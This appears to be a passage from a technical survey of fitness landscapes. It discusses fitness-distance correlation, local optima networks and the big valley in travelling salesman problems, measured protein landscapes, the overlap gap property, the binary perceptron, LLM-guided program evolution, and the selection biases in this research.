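r = average of (f − F) × (d − D), divided by (s × t)

Here F and D are the average score and distance, and s and t are the standard deviations of the scores and distances. If scores rise steadily towards the optimum, r is −1. By the usual rule of thumb, which Beaudoin and colleagues also followed, a problem is easy if r is −0.15 or lower and deceptive if it is 0.15 or higher. Values in between suggest a hard problem, unless a plot of scores against distances shows some pattern.

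The four-bit trap function makes a small example:

| Number of ones | Strings | Distance from 1111 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Over all 16 strings, the average distance is 2 and the average score is 1.31, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.10. The average product of the deviations from these averages is 0.375, so r = 0.375 / (1 × 1.10) = 0.34, and the rule correctly labels the function deceptive.

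Jones and Forrest report that the measure also indicates when a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ by one bit, will work better than ordinary binary. The measure is also consistent with the surprising results on the Tanese and Royal Road functions.

But r is an average over all strings, and a search visits very few of them. On the jump function with 100 bits and a gap of 20, fewer than one string in a billion lies in the gap. The correlation is therefore −1 to many decimal places, even though the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs more than 10^40 evaluations to cross the gap.

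It is just as easy to construct the opposite case, a simple problem that looks deceptive. Suppose the score of a 20-bit string is its number of zeros, which leads away from the string of all ones. The exceptions are a narrow ridge of 21 strings, running from all zeros through 1000…, 1100… and so on to all ones, along which the scores rise from 20 to 40. The correlation between score and distance from all ones is 0.999, so the function looks almost as deceptive as possible. The (1+1) algorithm still soon reaches all zeros or hits the ridge on the way. Each further step along the ridge takes about 53 tries, so the search takes roughly 1,000 evaluations in total.

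Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, built a counterexample for crossover. A string scores higher the fewer times it switches between 0 and 1, relative to the average for strings with the same number of ones. Flipping every bit leaves the switches in place, so each string near the optimum has a complement far from it with the same score, and r, the correlation between score and distance to the optimum, is practically zero. One-point crossover can still reach the optimum. Crossing 00011000 with its complement 11100111 after the third position produces 00000111, which has one switch instead of two. Crossing that child with its own complement after the fifth position produces 11111111.

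Exact complements rarely meet in a real population, but Altenberg found that a genetic algorithm with crossover and no mutation still solved the 24-bit version in all 200 runs. On 50 bits it succeeded in 41% of runs, after about a million evaluations, or a billionth of the search space. The correlation between distance and fitness predicted this success when Altenberg measured distance by the number of crossovers needed instead of the number of differing bits. A measure of clustering is therefore useful only to the extent that its distances match the steps the search takes.

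The measure also has the practical drawback that nobody can calculate r without already knowing the optimum, as *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) points out.

### Networks of local optima

A local optima network describes the landscape in more detail. *A Syntactic Adaptive Problem Solver Learning Landscape Structures for Scheduling* (2022) defines a version in which each node is a local optimum. An arrow runs from one node to a better one if a search restarted from the first can end at the second, and the arrow's weight is how often this happens. A funnel is a group of local optima whose arrows all lead to the same final solution.

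The network for the 20-bit trap function has only two nodes, because its only local optima are the strings of all zeros and all ones. If the search flips three random bits of the all-zeros string and climbs again, it always returns to all zeros, so no arrow connects the two nodes and each forms its own funnel. A landscape with thousands of local optima can be much easier to search than this one if its arrows all lead to the best solution.

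*Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) plots 2,511 local optima for the real problem of choosing which facts about an applicant a decision tree should use to approve credit. Many of these optima are the same distance from the nearest global optimum, which a single correlation coefficient would not show.

### The big valley and its funnels

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The distance between two tours is the number of links in one that are not in the other. Two random tours of 532 cities share about two links on average, so tours that share hundreds of links are far closer together than random ones.

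In 1994, Kenneth Boese and colleagues ran a simple local search on the traveling salesman problem from many random tours, then compared the lengths of the resulting locally optimal tours with the distances between them. Shorter tours were usually closer to the other local optima and to the best one. According to *How the Landscape of Random Job Shop Scheduling Instances Depends* (2011), these correlations were surprisingly high, so Boese pictured the local optima as a "big valley" with the best tour at the bottom.

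Researchers have since reported big valleys in several other problems, including satisfiability and factory scheduling. *EB-GLS* (2017) notes that the term has no agreed strict definition, and that not even every travelling salesman problem has a big valley. It confirms one in att532, a standard test problem with 532 cities, but finds none in u2319, which has 2,319 cities.

*Local Optima Networks* (2014) reports that the big valley holds across much of the search space but splits into several funnels around the local optima closest in length to the best tour. *Homotopic Convex Transformation* (2019) describes a later study that used local optima networks to examine four test problems and found that the valley broke up into sub-valleys in all four.

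A search that relies on smoothness can therefore settle in the wrong funnel, with a tour almost as short as the best one but no way to reach the best through small changes. The difference hardly matters to a delivery company, but someone who needs the exact optimum may find the last fraction of a percent the hardest part.

How much the funnels matter also depends on the program. *Nearest-Better Network for Visualizing and Analyzing Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) compares two of the strongest, LKH and EAX. LKH relies on local search, while EAX is a genetic algorithm that recombines links from two parent tours. When a deceptive tour lies near the best one, LKH tends to settle on it, but for EAX it is just another local optimum. EAX has more trouble when there are many optima, because its population spreads over all of them, leaving few tours near the best.

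### Measured protein landscapes

Biologists can measure a fitness landscape by making many variants of a gene and testing each one. Two variants are neighbours if they differ by a single mutation. As *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* explains, models by Stuart Kauffman and others predicted that rugged landscapes, with many peaks and valleys, would trap evolving populations on local optima.

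In 2023, Andrei Papkou, Andreas Wagner and colleagues tested this on the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, the enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They edited nine letters of the gene's DNA, which allows 4^9 = 262,144 variants, and measured how fast bacteria carrying each of more than 260,000 of them grew in the presence of the drug. *How far can you go?*, which surveys such measurements, reports that only 17,774 variants, or 6.8%, were viable.

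The landscape had 514 peaks, which is a lot but far fewer than the 9,400 or so expected if variants' scores were unrelated. Each variant has 27 neighbours, so by chance one in 28 would score higher than all its neighbours. The peaks were not much of an obstacle, because many paths of single mutations, each improving growth, led to the highest ones. The routes to different peaks started from overlapping regions, so chance largely determined which peak a population would reach.

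Part of this smoothness comes from the genetic code. The 17,774 viable variants encode only 1,630 different proteins, about 11 DNA variants for each, so many neighbours produce the same protein and would be expected to score alike. But the landscape is predictable beyond this redundancy, and *How far can you go?* reports that about 1,400 variants were enough to get 90% of the predictive power. It also describes a separate study of the same enzyme by D'Costa and colleagues, who found that the effect of a mutation depended strongly on which others were present, but that evolution could still reach the overall peak from most starting sequences.

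Newer antibody data show that the number of peaks is a poor measure of difficulty. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* examines ten positions in an antibody. Fixing one position in its original or mutated form leaves a landscape of nine positions. Mutating one influential position made the remaining landscape more rugged but its highest peak easier to reach.

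Uphill paths aren't always available, however. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* cites a simulation in which nearly a third of the improved variants could be reached only through a worse one. The paper adds that researchers usually know only a tiny part of a landscape. Even the nearly complete map of the resistance gene covers only nine DNA letters, which determine three of the protein's 159 amino acids, and about 10^207 proteins of that length are possible.

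### Random problems with a gap between solutions

For problems generated at random, mathematicians can prove how the solutions are arranged. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) describes the main tool. A problem has the overlap gap property if any two near-optimal solutions are either very close together or far apart, and some pairs are far apart.

Take 100 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution and split them into two groups whose sums are as nearly equal as possible. The smallest achievable difference is around 10 × 2^−100, or about 10^−29. Call a split good if its difference is below 10 × 2^−75. There are millions of good splits. To see how far apart they are, we can estimate the number of pairs of good splits that place exactly k numbers differently:

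2^100 × C(100, k) × 2^−150 = C(100, k) / 2^50

The first factor counts the choices for one split, C(100, k) counts the ways to pick the k numbers that move, and 2^−150 is roughly the chance that both splits are good. (Gamarnik's printed formula omits the first factor, but the conclusion is correct.) The result is about 90 trillion for k = 50, 0.015 for k = 10, and smaller for lower k. So almost certainly no two good splits differ in the placement of ten numbers or fewer.

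A split's score is a poor guide to whether a good split is nearby. Moving one number in a good split to the other group changes the difference by about 1.6 on average. A random split has a difference of about 8, so the neighbours of a good split are somewhat better than average, but very many other splits score just as well.

The gap rules out stable algorithms, whose answers change only slightly when the problem changes slightly. Suppose a stable algorithm solves the list above, and we then replace the numbers one at a time until all are new. The good splits of the old and new lists are unrelated, so the algorithm's last answer must be far from its first. Since each replacement changes the answer only a little, some answer along the way must lie at an intermediate distance from the first. But the gap also holds between good splits of different lists in the sequence, so that answer can't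 be good.

With pairs of solutions, this argument works only for differences smaller than about 2^(−N/2), where N is the number of items. Comparing larger groups of solutions extends it to 2^(−cN) for every positive c, and the best known fast algorithm leaves differences far larger than that. The theory also matches experience for cliques, which are groups of people who all know each other. If any two of a million people know each other with probability one half, the largest clique has about 33 members, but the best known fast algorithm, which is very simple, finds only about 20. As the number of people grows, its cliques approach half the size of the largest. Comparing larger groups of solutions again gives a gap, which begins at the size where this algorithm gets stuck.

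Gamarnik lists several kinds of algorithm that the gap rules out for particular problems, including local algorithms, message-passing algorithms and any algorithm whose answer is a low-degree polynomial in the input. Genetic algorithms and UCT aren't on the list. They choose between candidates by comparing scores, so a tiny change in one score can redirect the whole run, and someone would have to prove that they are stable before the gap could rule them out. The gap is still stronger evidence of hardness than clustering alone, which, as *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) explains, suggested why some random problems are hard but never led to a proof.

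An overlap gap doesn't make a problem hard for every algorithm. Li and Schramm proved in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) that finding the shortest path between two points in a random network has the gap. Two nearly shortest paths are either identical or share few links, so no stable algorithm can find them reliably. Yet Dijkstra's algorithm solves the problem quickly. It works outward from the start and records the shortest way to each point, rather than trying to improve a complete path. *Stable Algorithms Lower Bounds for Estimation from MMSE Discontinuities* (2026) adds more problems that specialised methods solve but stable algorithms don't, such as random parity codes.

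*Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (2025) shows that the gap disappears in another formulation of the same shortest-path problem. Changing the representation can therefore remove the obstacle, as it can with bit strings.

### The binary perceptron

The binary perceptron is the clearest case where search works even though almost all solutions are isolated. A perceptron is a single artificial neuron that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In the binary version, every weight is +1 or −1, and the task is to find weights that make the sum at least zero for every pattern in a list of random input patterns.

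*Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) proves that almost every solution is isolated, however few patterns there are per weight. The nearest other solution differs in more than some constant fraction of the weights. Physicists had predicted this for decades, but earlier proofs covered only a symmetric version of the problem.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 weights and 3,000 patterns whose entries are also +1 or −1. The sums are typically about 100 in size, and if we treat them as independent, about 47 of the 3,000 will be exactly zero. Flipping one weight raises or lowers each sum by 2, so it has a one-half chance of breaking each of these 47 patterns. The chance that it breaks none is about 1 in 10^14, and there are only 10,000 weights to flip.

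Even so, fast algorithms solve this problem. According to *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026), solutions exist for up to about 0.83 patterns per weight, and a 2026 algorithm by Jo and Lee provably finds one for up to 0.327. With 10,000 weights, the algorithm handles up to 3,270 patterns, while solutions exist for up to about 8,300.

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, explained how this is possible when there are few patterns per weight. Their algorithm first sets most of the weights arbitrarily. It then finds the patterns with the lowest sums and gives each weight in the next block the sign that raises the sum for most of those patterns. It repeats this with fewer patterns and smaller blocks until no sum is below zero. Its solutions belong to a huge cluster connected by single flips, in which the most distant solutions differ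 in almost all weights. Gong and Li's theorem implies that this cluster contains only a tiny fraction of all solutions.

The two kinds of solution differ in how much slack they have. If every sum in the example above is at least 10, rather than at least zero, we can flip any five weights without breaking a pattern. Abbe and colleagues proved that almost all solutions with this kind of slack lie in large clusters. An algorithm that keeps raising the lowest sums creates slack, so it tends to reach these clusters even if it wasn't designed to find them.

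In principle, an algorithm could also find isolated solutions, but two results from 2026 make this unlikely for common types of algorithm. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 84%. If it nearly always finds some solution, that solution is almost never isolated. Li and Schoenbach proved that the probability falls to zero as the problem grows for online algorithms, which must fix each weight before seeing the inputs for the next. For a solution to be isolated, only one setting of the last few weights can work, and an online algorithm has to choose each of them without knowing what comes next.

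Search can therefore succeed even if a typical solution has no others nearby, provided that some solutions do. The perceptron's score is also fairly smooth around an isolated solution. In the example, flipping one weight of a solution breaks about 24 of the 3,000 patterns, so if the score is the number of patterns satisfied, the solution's neighbours still score about 99% of the maximum. The goal of a jump function, by contrast, is surrounded by bad candidates.

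### Programs that language models mutate

Since 2023, researchers have built evolutionary algorithms that search for computer programs, using a language model to mutate them. The best known are Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), both keep a database of programs, put high-scoring ones into the model's prompt, and score the new program the model writes.

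Using a language model to mutate programs changes which programs count as neighbours. If mutation replaced random characters, nearly every neighbour of a working program would fail to run. A language model can rewrite 50 lines at once and still produce a program that runs. It can turn a slow sorting method into a fast one in a single step, even though a program halfway between the two would not work. A landscape that is deceptive for small edits can therefore be easy to search with a model trained on both methods. However, programs unlike anything in the model's training data may become harder to reach.

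The neighbours also depend on what else is in the prompt. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes the prompt used in OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. The prompt contains one parent program and three to five others from the archive, chosen for high scores or for being different. The new program can borrow from all of them, as in crossover. A single step can go further in *AgenticEvolve*, because the model can run its own experiments before it submits a program for scoring.

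Most of these systems keep an archive of varied programs so that a good early design doesn't take over the population. OpenEvolve uses MAP-Elites, with cells for programs of different lengths and degrees of novelty, and divides the population into separate islands. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) adapts AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that shorten prompts, using six islands with 48 cells each. It periodically copies the best programs on each island to the two neighboring islands, so that good ideas spread without making all islands alike.

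Experiments that switch off parts of these systems give some evidence on clustering. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) compares three ways of choosing the parent program in a search for dense circle packings. Always starting from the initial program did worst. Always starting from the best program so far did better, so good programs tend to have good neighbours under the model's edits. Choosing among many programs, favouring good ones, did best, which suggests that the landscape also has local optima where a greedy search gets stuck.

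*ParEVO* (2026) evolves programs that run on many processors at once. It reports that without the archive, the search often got stuck on a flawed algorithm and kept patching its code instead of trying another approach. The full system found fast programs where simpler versions sometimes found none that worked, but it also used a specially trained model, so the archive may not be the only cause of the improvement.

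Variety alone doesn't make an archive good. In tests of *LEVI* (2026) on two scheduling problems, the version with the most varied archive had filled it with low-scoring programs, while the full system's archive was less varied but held better programs. *EvoPref* (2026) reports that removing the archive lowered coverage from 82.5% to 71.2%. This is limited evidence for the value of variety, because coverage measures variety, which an archive preserves almost by definition, and because the system evolves variants of a language model rather than programs.

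The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, evolves coding agents that modify their own code. It keeps an archive of every agent that still works, so that a mediocre one can later become the ancestor of a good one. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. Newer language models score far higher on that test without such a search, but a version of the system that always modified the most recent agent improved much less, which supports keeping an archive.

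### How selection distorts the picture

Nobody has drawn a random sample of the problems people want to solve and measured how often good solutions cluster. Problems enter the literature for reasons that often favor clustering.

One reason is that the measures require a known optimum. Researchers can't plot scores against distance from the best tour until someone has found that tour, which for large problems usually means that a search succeeded. If the best solution is isolated and every search has missed it, researchers will measure distances from the best solution they know, which may well have other good solutions clustered around it.

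Sampling adds to this, because researchers find local optima by running local searches, and *Homotopic Convex Transformation* cites evidence that such searches find good local optima more often than bad ones. *Nearest-Better Network for Visualizing and Analyzing Combinatorial Optimization Problems* also reports that its networks are biased, with few samples near the centres of funnels and the best tours. Such samples would almost never include an isolated optimum.

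The choice of test problems can also make a measure look more reliable than it is. Altenberg suspected that fitness-distance correlation might have worked so well because of the functions Jones had tried, and then constructed one where it failed. Similarly, theorists looked for the overlap gap mainly in problems they already believed to be hard, found it there, and came to see it as a sign of hardness. Li and Schramm then found it in shortest paths, an easy problem, and they suggest checking the other easy problems from introductory algorithms courses one by one.

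The evidence from proteins also has a selection effect, because biologists start from natural proteins, which evolved by accumulating small changes that worked. There may be excellent proteins that can't be reached this way, but biologists wouldn't find them in living cells. The smoothness around natural proteins is therefore good evidence about the proteins evolution has reached, but weaker evidence about proteins in general.

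Program evolution needs a score that a computer can calculate quickly and that rewards partial progress, which excludes many problems at the outset. Researchers also have little reason to publish a long run that found nothing. The published successes show that language models can make some landscapes searchable, but there is no count of the failures to compare them with.
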